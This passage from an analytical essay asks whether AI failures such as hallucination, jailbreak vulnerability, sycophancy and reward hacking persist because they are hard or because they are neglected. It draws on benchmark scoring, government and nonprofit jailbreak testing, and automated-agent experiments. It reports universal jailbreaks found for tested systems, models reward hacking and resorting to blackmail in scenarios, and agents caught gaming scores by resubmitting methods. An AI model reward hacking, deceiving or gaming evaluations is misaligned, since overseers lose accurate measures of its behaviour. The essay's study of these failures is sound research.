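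The list overstates the effort spent on defences because it is unfiltered, includes attacks, and has widened in subject. Waseda University's entries for August 2026 include many papers on language models, one of them about hallucination, and a defence for users of the anonymity network Tor. If one in ten of Carlini's 13,697 papers was a serious attempt to make classifiers robust, and each attempt took one researcher-year, the failure's persistence would raise the probability of intractability from 20% to 40%, using the earlier illustrative values. If half the papers were such attempts and each took two researcher-years, the probability would be 59%.

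The error rate under attack also fell a little, from 33.9% with the 2021 defence to 28.9% with the 2023 one. If the list of papers grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, it grew about two and a half times between those two defences, so the error rate fell by about 12% each time the number of papers doubled. At that pace, halving the remaining errors would take roughly fifty times as many papers. This estimate is crude because it relies on two scores and an assumed growth rate, but it suggests that the failure responds very slowly to work. Adversarial examples are the clearest candidate for an AI failure that has persisted despite serious effort.

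### How scoring rewards guessing

The literature on hallucination is also large, though nobody seems to keep a count like Carlini's. Kalai and colleagues cite a review that lists nine suspected causes, including overconfidence, randomness in how models choose words, and facts that are rare in the training text. They also cite several remedies that partly work, such as letting a model search for information or checking whether its answers to related questions agree. They argue that hallucination persists despite this work because of how benchmarks are scored.

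To see how common the problem is, they examined ten influential benchmarks. Eight came from two popular leaderboards, and the other two were SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with hallucinations, so a reply that admits ignorance may score lower than one that hallucinates.

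The incentive is easy to calculate. Let q be the model's chance of being right, and let L be the number of points it loses for a wrong answer. A right answer earns one point and abstaining earns nothing. Guessing then earns, on average,

q − (1 − q)L

which is greater than zero only if q is greater than L/(1 + L). The table shows the average score from guessing.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
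|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

When wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing always raises a model's expected score. With penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 50%, 75% or 90% sure, respectively.

Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of scoring rule matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26%, and declined to answer the other 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made almost three times as many errors. If a correct answer earns one point, any penalty above about 0.04 points per error reverses the order. With a penalty of one point, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions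 and the newer model −4.

A good test alone is not enough to fix hallucination, because training a model to admit ignorance lowers its score on every test that rewards guessing. Simpler faults don't have this problem. If a model starts too many replies with "Certainly", a developer can measure that and train it away with barely any effect on other scores. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* presents a benchmark that separates wrong answers from questions a model did not attempt, yet people often report only models' accuracy on it. Kalai and colleagues therefore want the established benchmarks to penalise errors and to state the penalty in each question, so that a model can guess when that is harmless and otherwise abstain.

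Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this proposal on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple remedy for hallucination in which the model answers each SimpleQA question twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, so a developer who cared about the headline score would have rejected it. When the questions stated how errors would count, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty.

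The result with no penalty is weaker than it looks, because the researchers changed the remedy so that the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, which could hardly hurt accuracy. But the main comparison still shows a working remedy that ordinary scoring discourages.

### Was the effort misdirected?

If this argument is right, much of the work on hallucination was misdirected. Researchers built detectors, remedies and new hallucination tests, while the tests that developers cared about most kept rewarding hallucination. Few people tried to change those tests, so one cause of a heavily studied failure was neglected. This may be because nobody in particular was responsible for the work. Developers don't control the major benchmarks, and a developer whose models abstain more often will drop in the rankings unless the benchmarks change first.

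The evidence that scoring is a major cause is still mostly indirect. Vempala, one of Kalai's co-authors, described the 2025 work in a talk as "entirely theoretical". The 2026 experiment studied prompts and scores, and didn't train any model under a different scoring rule. OpenAI had also already trained gpt-5-thinking-mini to decline half the questions on SimpleQA, with a small loss of accuracy, while the main benchmarks stayed the same. The scoring incentive was evidently too weak to prevent that. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and blaming the field's benchmarks is convenient for a developer, although they state their argument openly enough for others to check.

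The 2026 experiment also suggests that new scoring wouldn't be enough by itself. Even with penalties of 3 and 9 stated in the question, all four models guessed so often without the remedy that they scored below zero, worse than if they had never answered. Past training may have made guessing a habit, or the models may be poor at judging their own confidence, which could be harder to fix.

### Does theory make hallucination unavoidable?

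Several theoretical results seem to imply that hallucination is intractable. The best known is a minimum error rate after pretraining, based on facts that appear only once in the training text. Kalai and Vempala first derived it in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

The proof has narrow assumptions. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't infer from patterns. The original version has no prompts and no option to say "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that it also doesn't define truth separately from the training source. In this framework, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates if and only if it produces statements that aren't in Wikipedia.

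The 2025 paper added prompts and abstentions, and proved a more general bound. Imagine giving the model a mixture of true statements and random errors, half of each, and using the probability it assigns to each statement to sort them. Then

rate of errors in generated text ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting mistakes) − V/E − δ

Here V is the number of valid statements, E is the number of possible errors, and δ measures how far the model is from being *calibrated*. A calibrated model gives the statements it considers likely about as much total probability as they have in the training text. For birthdays, V/E is small, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions a birthday, the model can't tell true statements about it from false ones better than chance, so its judgments will be wrong half the time. Twice one half is one, so a calibrated model that states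 such a date will almost always be wrong.

The bound allows a model to avoid these errors if δ is large. Pretraining keeps δ small because rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions of the training text if δ were large. Post-training optimizes for other goals and can make the model less calibrated in this sense. A model that answers every question about an unfamiliar birthday with "I don't know" has a large δ and makes no errors. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It has a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and it says "I don't know" to everything else.

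Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that hallucination is inevitable, using a proof from the theory of computation. Given any list of computable models, they define the correct answer to every possible input so that each model gets some wrong. The proof counts any output that differs from the correct answer as a hallucination, even if the model abstains. It therefore shows that no model can answer everything correctly, but doesn't show that a model must state falsehoods.

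Abstaining to avoid errors still limits what a model can produce. Other theorists whom Kalai and colleagues cite have shown that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output. Solving hallucination is intractable if it means answering every question correctly. These theorems don't rule out a model that admits ignorance instead of making things up, and the difficulty threshold for that could be fairly low.

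### What has changed since 2025

Most benchmarks have not changed their scoring. Kalai and colleagues reported in April 2026 that the vast majority of popular evaluations still gave no credit for abstaining. Exceptions include AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025. Its main score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and ignores refusals. The October 2026 update, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, appears alongside a revised test of legal work that gives no credit to a document with a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

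AA-Omniscience defines a model's hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right. When the test launched, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, 28%, according to Artificial Analysis (2025). The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high. In October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. An update to the test removed questions that had become too easy, so the old and new rates aren't exactly comparable. But the rate excludes questions that a model answers correctly, so dropping easy ones should have little effect on it. In about a year, Google's models seem to have gone from guessing on most of the questions they couldn't answer to guessing on few of them.

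Low rates are still far from universal. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but only the third-highest net score, 46. This implies that it was wrong on about 22% of all questions, which is more than two-thirds of those it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54, and its published figures imply that it was right on about 59% of questions and wrong on about 5%. A developer that looks only at accuracy would prefer Fable 5.1. Earlier in the year, GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model at 57%, but its net score of 20 in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* implies that it was wrong on 37% of questions and declined or partly answered only 6%.

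A model can also easily lower its hallucination rate without becoming more useful, by declining to answer nearly everything it doesn't know, even if it knows very little. In rankings from after GPT-6 Astra's release, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. Gemini 4 Carbon's result is more impressive because it combines a low rate with many correct answers. Memorisation is unlikely to explain this, since scores on the test's public and private questions are nearly identical across 86 models.

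These results favour neglect over intractability as the explanation for this kind of hallucination. Developers can reduce it a lot, and some have done so quickly. Scoring is less clearly the cause, because the published scores don't show what Google changed, and Anthropic's models had the lowest rates when the new test launched, before it could have influenced them. AA-Omniscience also covers only factual recall, so a model that has learned to decline such questions may still misreport a document a user gives it.

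### Counting effort by cause

The total amount of work on hallucination is a poor guide to how hard it is to fix if little of that work addressed a major cause. Suppose, for illustration, that people have spent 5,000 researcher-years on hallucination, 50 of them on scoring. With the same values as before, if hallucination persists after 5,000 researcher-years of work, there is a 49% chance that it is intractable. But if scoring is now the reason it persists, only the 50 researcher-years are relevant, and the chance is 27%.

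In practice, nobody can be sure which cause is responsible. If scoring and the other causes seem equally likely at first, the chance of intractability is 35%. The failure's persistence raises the probability that scoring is responsible from 50% to 64%, because a cause that few people have worked on is more likely to have survived. An estimate of effort should therefore list the suspected causes of a failure, assign each paper or project to the causes it could have removed, and keep a separate total for each cause. For hallucination, a paper on better search would count towards missing knowledge, and a campaign to change a leaderboard would count towards scoring. A new hallucination test would count towards neither, since it only measures the failure.

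Splitting effort by cause makes it easier to explain away failed work, because someone can always propose a cause that nobody has addressed and conclude that the real effort was close to zero. A proposed cause should count only as far as there is evidence for it. Scoring can be tested directly. A developer could train two copies of a model, one with rewards for accuracy alone and one with a penalty for errors, and compare how often they hallucinate on questions unlike those used in training. If the rates were the same, scoring would be a poor explanation, and the larger total would be the better guide to difficulty. Anyone who thinks the thousands of papers on adversarial examples missed the cause should likewise have to name it and propose a test.

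## Do failures shrink where developers work hardest on them?

Outsiders who can't measure the effort spent on a failure can still compare failures. If a model does far better on the failure its developer prioritized than on similar ones, the developer could probably have improved the others too, so their weak results look like neglect. Comparing two failures in one model holds the company, its techniques and the model's general ability constant, while comparing several developers on one failure holds the difficulty of the problem roughly constant.

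In the earlier probability model, how much such a comparison adds depends heavily on how alike the two failures are. Suppose a developer fixed failure A within 1,000 researcher-years, while failure B persists after 10 researcher-years. Considered on its own, B has a 24% chance of being intractable. Now suppose there is some chance that B is exactly as hard as A, and that A is otherwise no evidence about B. B's chance of being intractable falls to 13% if the chance of equal difficulty is 50%, and to 3% if it is 90%.

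### Safeguards against misuse

Misuse safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model to do harm, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring its answers. Much of the public evidence on them comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested more than 30 leading AI systems since 2023. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI recorded how long its experts took to find a universal jailbreak, a way past the safeguards that works for a range of harmful requests. They found one for every system they tested.

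The time needed varied greatly. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about AISI's testing, Davies (2025) gave rounded figures for some of the comparisons.

| Comparison | Weaker protection | Stronger protection | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leading models released six months apart, both tested on biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours | 40 |
| One model, tested on other harmful requests and on biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours | 30 |
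| Recent models from different developers, tested on biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours | 10 |

AISI doesn't name the two models in the top row, so they may come from different companies. The middle row is the best evidence of neglect, because a difference within one model can't come from its general capability or the size of its developer's budget. Davies attributes this difference to companies investing specifically in some types of misuse request. AISI likewise thinks differences between developers usually reflect how much effort and money or other resources each has put into defences. It works with several of them on their safeguards, so it is well placed to judge, but it gives no figures for their effort.

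AISI's list of publications in late November 2026 includes no second edition of the report, but other organisations have made newer comparisons. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which compares four leading models under identical conditions. The estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed by more than a hundredfold between models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in the chemical, biological and cyber domains it tested. It also reports that every weakness in the other two models belongs to a known class with existing defences, and that other developers already use the methods needed to close the gap.

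If FAR.AI is right, two developers have reached a level of protection that is therefore not intractable for the others, which a count of failed work could not establish. FAR.AI estimates that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of steady investment, but it does not estimate how many people worked on them. It is also promoting a minimum standard built from these defences, which gives it a reason to stress that the gap is fixable. It tested only one collection of attacks, so the two strongest models may do worse against others.

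### What the testers' hours measure

The hours in the table are the time testers spent, so they measure the result of the developers' work rather than the effort behind it. A fortyfold improvement doesn't imply forty times the effort. A small team might have added one monitoring system that made every attack much slower, or a large team might have spent a year on methods that failed before finding one that worked.

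The hours also depend on the testers' skill and tools. Davies calls time "a pretty rough metric" and says attackers have become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress. If AISI's experts had become more skilled by the later test, the fortyfold figure understates the improvement. But in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for testing the best-defended systems, which could reduce the expert time needed even if the safeguards stayed the same. AISI also notes that progress can look rapid or very slight depending on which systems and types of misuse one measures, so two models are not enough to establish a trend.

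It would be circular to infer a developer's effort from the testers' hours and then use that effort to explain the hours, so evidence of effort has to come from somewhere else. For misuse, disclosed mitigations provide some. AISI mentions a safety training method from OpenAI, real-time monitoring from Anthropic, and increased work by companies on finding and fixing universal jailbreaks. It adds that some monitoring models may be designed for only one category of request. A monitor built only for biological misuse would be direct evidence that the developer gave that category priority.

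### Other reasons for uneven results

Biological misuse may simply be easier to guard against. Davies describes the requests AISI tested as "a pretty narrow category", and AISI notes that categories with fewer harmless uses may be easier to defend without making the model less useful. Refusing detailed questions about dangerous pathogens will affect relatively few legitimate users, while a model that refuses questions about software vulnerabilities will be of little use to the people who fix them.

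Comparing developers helps to test this explanation. If biological misuse were easy to guard against, every developer should do well on it, but AISI needed ten times longer to get past the safeguards on some recent models than on others, so protection there takes work. That doesn't prove that the same work would succeed elsewhere. But in FAR.AI's tests, the two strongest models also resisted attacks in the cyber domain, so effort seems to help in at least one category with many legitimate uses.

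A developer may also leave a good defence unused. AISI says protection is uneven partly because companies choose where to deploy their most advanced safeguards. They may hold a safeguard back because of its cost, or because they worry the model would refuse too many harmless requests.

Such trade-offs can easily appear by chance when a comparison covers only four or seven models, as many comparisons of safeguards do. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared how safely models behaved when asked to carry out harmful tasks with how often they recognised harmless records of an AI agent's work as harmless. Among the first seven models, those that did better on one tended to do worse on the other, with a correlation of −0.64. Among 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation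 of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other. Safeguards may still make models less useful, because judging records isn't the same as answering harmless requests.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are a clearer case of real difficulty. According to the summary of Davies's talk, they are about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed models. Their developers can't keep a monitor running on someone else's computer or repair a weakness after release, and AISI has seen only limited progress even in academic work. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing hazardous data before training was an effective safeguard for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo it. A company that releases open weights could therefore work as hard as its competitors to prevent misuse and still do much worse, so its poor result would be weak evidence of neglect.

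Comparisons of different models from one company can mislead too. The AI security company Gray Swan publishes the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives results on up to 17 tests for each model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google had the best result for resisting malicious instructions hidden in material that a model reads (2.3% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts) and one of the worst for reward hacking (62.8%). The first result is for Gemini 4 Argon and the second is for Gemini 3.8 Flash, an earlier model, so they don't show that Google worked on one failure and neglected the other. A third model, Gemini 4 Neon, reward hacked in only 8.0% of runs, so much of the apparent difference between the two failures comes from comparing different models.

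Even within one model, the percentages are hard to compare because they measure different things. Gemini 4 Neon's 5.7% for chemical misuse is the chance that one attempt gets past its safeguards, while its 8.0% for reward hacking is the share of ordinary tasks on which it cheated. Comparing its rank among other models on each test is fairer, though the ranks also depend on which models Gray Swan included.

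### Failures that shrink as models become more capable

A failure can also become rarer without any work aimed at it, because models' general knowledge and reasoning improve. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured how far this could explain results on common safety benchmarks. The title refers to presenting general capability gains as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. After putting the scores on the same scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, where higher always meant safer, and calculated the correlation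 between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the orders are identical and −100% if one is the reverse of the other.

| What the benchmark measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Giving replies that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Avoiding discrimination in decisions | 33.2% |
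| Resisting jailbreaks (three tests) | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Avoiding sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the ability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues count anything below 40% as low. They conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined are closely tied to capability. So if a developer's models get better at avoiding misconceptions, we can't infer that anyone there worked on the problem. Not working on it may also have been sensible, since Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers leave aside failures that will probably disappear in larger models and work on those that will remain.

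The choice of measure can decide whether a failure seems to track capability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while another, the root mean square calibration error, had only 20.1%. The reason is that

Brier score = average of (accuracy − confidence)² + average of accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

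where accuracy means how often the model is right at a given level of confidence. The first term is the calibration error (squared). The second gets smaller as the model becomes highly accurate, even if it is no better at judging its own confidence. Counts of hallucinations have a similar problem, because a model that knows more will make fewer false statements even if it guesses just as readily when it doesn't know. The hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience, which ignores correct answers, mostly avoids this.

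A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that capability caused the differences in scores. The companies with the most capable models probably also spend the most on post-training, so effort and capability may rise together. Ren and colleagues' results for 27 base models, which have not yet been trained as assistants, partly answer this objection. Among these models, the correlation was still 69.7% for TruthfulQA and −65.6% for sycophancy, so post-training can't be the main cause of those correlations.

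Greater capability is a poor explanation for better misuse safeguards. In Ren and colleagues' data, the more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak. In data from a public competition, AISI found that more capable models tended to be slightly harder to jailbreak, but capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The competition covered many kinds of harmful request, so the figure isn't specific to biological misuse. Neither result suggests that a smarter model would become forty times harder to jailbreak without targeted work.

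Later studies have tested the link between capability and safety with other benchmarks and mostly found it weak or unstable. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests models' inclination towards harmful actions when they work as agents, found a correlation of about 0.10 between general capability and safety. Wang and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail or leak information. Across 21 models, the more capable ones behaved worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation nearly disappeared across 40 models (−0.16) and averaged close to zero within individual developers. This suggests differences between developers produced much of the original pattern. The researchers treat all their analyses as exploratory. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reused Ren and colleagues' code and data to select benchmarks, so it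 isn't an independent test of their findings.

Conlon and Schwardmann found a flat trend in sycophancy since 2024, but given the negative correlation, developers may have put a lot of effective work into a failure that looks untouched. Models have become much more capable over that time. If more capable models still tended to be more sycophantic, sycophancy should have increased, and developers' work could have roughly cancelled the increase. This is only a possibility, because Ren and colleagues' benchmark tests whether a model repeats the answer a user prefers, while Conlon and Schwardmann measured one-sided advice. The correlation may also have changed since 2024, as the blackmail result did when Wang and colleagues added newer models.

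## What happens when the effort spent on a fix is measured from the start?

Someone who logs every attempt to fix an AI failure can observe directly how hard the failure is to fix, without guessing at unpublished work or at how a team divides its time. Researchers at Anthropic and in its fellowship programme published three experiments of roughly this kind in 2026. AI agents did most of the research in all three, which makes the work unusually easy to count.

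The largest such study is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), in which agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures in small open-weight models. Anthropic's website has the same study under a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The narrower title is more accurate, because all ten failures already had public benchmarks.

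### How the agents worked

A team of five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Before they started, four other agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods. Each of the five then repeatedly chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one GPU (a processor suited to AI training), submitted it for scoring, and posted the result for the other four to read. The rules forbade copying answers from a stronger model or training on benchmark questions, and a monitoring model read the agents' code to enforce them. A typical team had about 150 methods scored.

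Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, the score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed:

share closed = (result after training − result before) / (1 − result before)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 on a benchmark has closed half the gap to 1. The overall score was the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark (for three benchmarks, the cube root of their product), which penalises uneven progress. Shares of 90%, 90% and 10% have an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. If any benchmark fails to improve, the overall score is zero.

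Chen and colleagues also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, school mathematics or following precise instructions. A result counted as clearly worse only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay below the original model's.

Chen and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether a method had changed the model's behaviour or only its benchmark scores. The first was a held-out benchmark that the agents never saw, which measured the same failure with different material. The second was a set of audits with Petri, Anthropic's tool for simulated conversations. Each conversation lasted one, three or five turns, and a judge scored its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The audits are the more independent test, because the held-out benchmark was also used to choose among the leading methods.

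### Results for the ten failures

The table gives the best score for each failure and how many hours the agents needed to beat the best idea from a human researcher. The researchers repeated the chosen method on a second, larger model, and the table also shows how much larger that model was.

| Failure, as tested | Gap closed | Size of second model | Hours to beat best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
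| Reward hacking | 96% | 2.0 times | 0.0 |
| Deception (stating what it believes to be false, under pressure) | 82% | 4.5 times | 9.7 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in material it reads) | 79% | 2.0 times | 2.8 |
| Jailbreaks | 67% | 1.8 times | 14.5 |
| Social bias | 60% | 2.0 times | 6.7 |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times | No human ideas |
| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times | 3.5 |
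| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | 40% | 2.7 times | No human ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2.0 times | No human ideas |
| Sycophancy (giving way to a user's stated belief) | 26% | 2.0 times | 7.4 |

The top method also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to the larger models. In the audits, the trained models behaved better for almost every failure and conversation length.

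Audits and benchmarks sometimes show different amounts of improvement. On prompt injection, the best method lowered the score in three-turn audits from 8.7 to 2.1, 86% of the way to a perfect 1. On deception, it lowered the score only from 7.5 to 5.7, 28% of the way, even though it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks. Two failures can therefore look almost equally fixed on benchmarks when much more of the behaviour remains in one than in the other.

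The low score for sycophancy combines very different results. The best method closed 68% of the gap on a test of feedback on users' work and 33% on a test of judgements about personal conflicts. Given those results, the overall score implies that it closed less than 10% on the remaining benchmark, which tests whether the model keeps to a correct answer when a user suggests a wrong one. This may be partly because the model has only about two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and may have learned few facts reliably. The ten scores are a poor ranking of difficulty in any case, because each failure had its own benchmarks and the teams worked on five different models.

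In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues had a team work on prompt injection with only one benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark and 69% on the held-out one, but it closed only 2% on a third and widened the gap by 12% on a fourth. Anyone who had run only the first two would have thought the problem mostly fixed. Three teams worked on jailbreaks with one benchmark each, and each team's best method made almost no difference on average across the benchmarks that team hadn't worked on.

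### Comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The experimenters then implemented the ideas, trained each model three times, and scored it as they had scored the agents' models.

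The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average, while the agents' best methods averaged 85% over several runs. But Anthropic puts the agents' best method only about 20% ahead of the best human proposal. All nine human ideas scored zero on reward hacking and social bias, so the agents needed zero hours to beat them on reward hacking. An idea could score zero by failing the capability check or by leaving a single benchmark unimproved, so some of these ideas may have helped a little.

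The comparison is unequal because the human researchers could not test an idea, see what went wrong and try again. By the time the agents passed them, a team of agents had spent about 32 agent-hours and had probably scored at least 20 methods. The published example for deception suggests that testing accounts for most of the agents' lead. The best human idea and the best agent method both train the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gives without it. The agents' version adds several refinements of the kind found by trial and error, such as pairs of examples that differ only in whether a statement is true.

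An experiment with the human ideas supports this reading. Chen and colleagues started each of 30 new runs from a human idea and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so a shortage of good initial ideas was probably not the obstacle to fixing these failures. A similar human researcher with a GPU and two weeks might have done as well as the agents, but nobody tested that.

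### What the fixes cost

An agent cost roughly $4 an hour in inference, the computation needed to run the model, so five agents working for 48 hours cost at most $960 per failure. A hundred and fifty half-hour training runs add 75 GPU-hours, or $225 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour. Scoring the trained models takes more GPU time, which the study doesn't price. A more cautious estimate uses the rate from an earlier experiment with a similar design, $22 per agent-hour including training. At that rate, the 240 agent-hours would cost $5,280, less than the $6,000 for a 40-hour week of one human researcher at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid.

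240 agent-hours are about 0.12 researcher-years if an agent-hour is worth one hour of a skilled person's time, and about 1.2 if it is worth ten hours. The earlier examples ranged from 1 to 100,000 researcher-years, so the higher figure is just above the bottom of that range and the lower one is below it.

Measuring effort from the start shows the difficulty of a fix much more directly than counting failed attempts, which only puts a lower limit on the difficulty threshold. A recorded effort that succeeds puts an upper limit on the threshold for the level of improvement it reached.

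But the limit covers only the last stage of the work. People had already built the benchmarks and the software that ran the agents, and had written a large literature on how to fix these failures. The agents relied heavily on that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods followed one published technique, in which a model learns from its own non-sycophantic answers. Without internet access, agents given the literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap on sycophancy, and agents without it closed 20.7%. There was only one run of each kind, and Chen and colleagues warn that repeated runs vary by more than this difference, so the value of the survey is uncertain. Still, a thousand dollars is the price of a fix to someone who starts with what the field knew in 2026, and starting from nothing would have cost far more.

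### What the curve of progress adds

Suppose two failures both end with a score of 25% after 48 hours. The first was already at 24% after two hours, while the second was at 10% after a day and still improving when the time ran out. More work of the same kind would probably help only with the second. An outsider who sees just one score per model release can't tell these cases apart.

On average across the ten failures, the teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. Two longer experiments show the later part of the curve better. In each, twelve agents with eight GPUs apiece worked for a week on a larger model, GLM-4-32B in one and Qwen2.5-72B in the other. They tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once, including deception, sycophancy and emotional reliance. The score came from a Petri audit and was the share of the ten behaviours that improved,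 multiplied by the geometric mean of the gaps closed on those behaviours.

| Time worked | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 1 day | 17.1% | 20.2% |
| About 3 days | 18.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 days | 21.6% | 38.7% |

On the 32B model, each doubling of the time added about 1.7 percentage points on average. If that continued, getting from 21.6% to 40% would take about 11 more doublings, or about 2,000 times as much time. The 72B model improved much faster at first, but its last 112 submissions, made over 80 hours, brought no further improvement. Extrapolating from its first three days would have badly overestimated its later progress. The two models' scores aren't directly comparable because the models started from different levels.

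These longer runs were far more expensive. Running twelve agents for a week cost about $8,000 in inference at $4 per agent-hour. The agents also had 96 GPUs, which came to about 16,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $48,000 at the assumed price. For larger models, measuring effort only in agent-hours would leave out most of the cost.

A curve that records the best score so far has its own bias, because it can only go up. If 150 methods were all equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top-scoring method would look about 8 points better than it was. The researchers' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of the flagged methods became a reported winner. Luck can't explain a gain of 80 or 90 points, or gains on a benchmark the agents never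 saw, but it could explain a small improvement late in a run.

Some of the late gains also appeared only on the benchmarks. For deception and prompt injection, Chen and colleagues audited four methods each from different places on the leaderboard. A method from the middle did about as well as the winner on deception (5.4 against 5.7) and nearly as well on prompt injection (2.5 against 2.1). With so few methods, they can't tell whether the benefit of a higher benchmark score stops or only becomes too small to detect.

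### A flat curve with the wrong tools

When progress stops, the failure may be intractable, or the methods may be wrong for it. Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy experiment with the same model, benchmarks and training time, but restricted what the agents could change.

| What the agents could change | Best score |
|---|---|
| The training data, using only public datasets | 6.0% |
| The training data, including data they generated | 4.5% |
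| The same, plus an objective that keeps the model's answers close to those of a frozen copy of itself | 18.7% |
| Anything | 26.4% |

The team that could generate its own data tried more methods than any other team and still came last. Someone reading only its log would see plenty of effort and almost no progress, as expected from an intractable failure. But the same agents did about six times better (26.4% against 4.5%) when they could use other kinds of training. This is an example of misdirected effort under controlled conditions, and it shows that even a perfect record of hours can mislead if it leaves out which methods people tried. There was only one run of each kind, but the gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

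The limit on side effects mattered just as much in the week-long runs, where Chen and colleagues also rejected any model that refused harmless requests more often than the original. On the 32B model, the best submission that passed closed 21.6% of the gap, but a rejected one closed 48.0%. For sycophancy and encouraging delusions, the corresponding figures were 16.7% and 64.5%. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed the test for excessive refusals. It was therefore fairly easy to make this model safer, but much harder to do so without making it less helpful. The difficulty threshold depends heavily on which side effects are acceptable, as it did when developers tried to reduce sycophancy without losing warmth.

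### Do cheap fixes work on other models?

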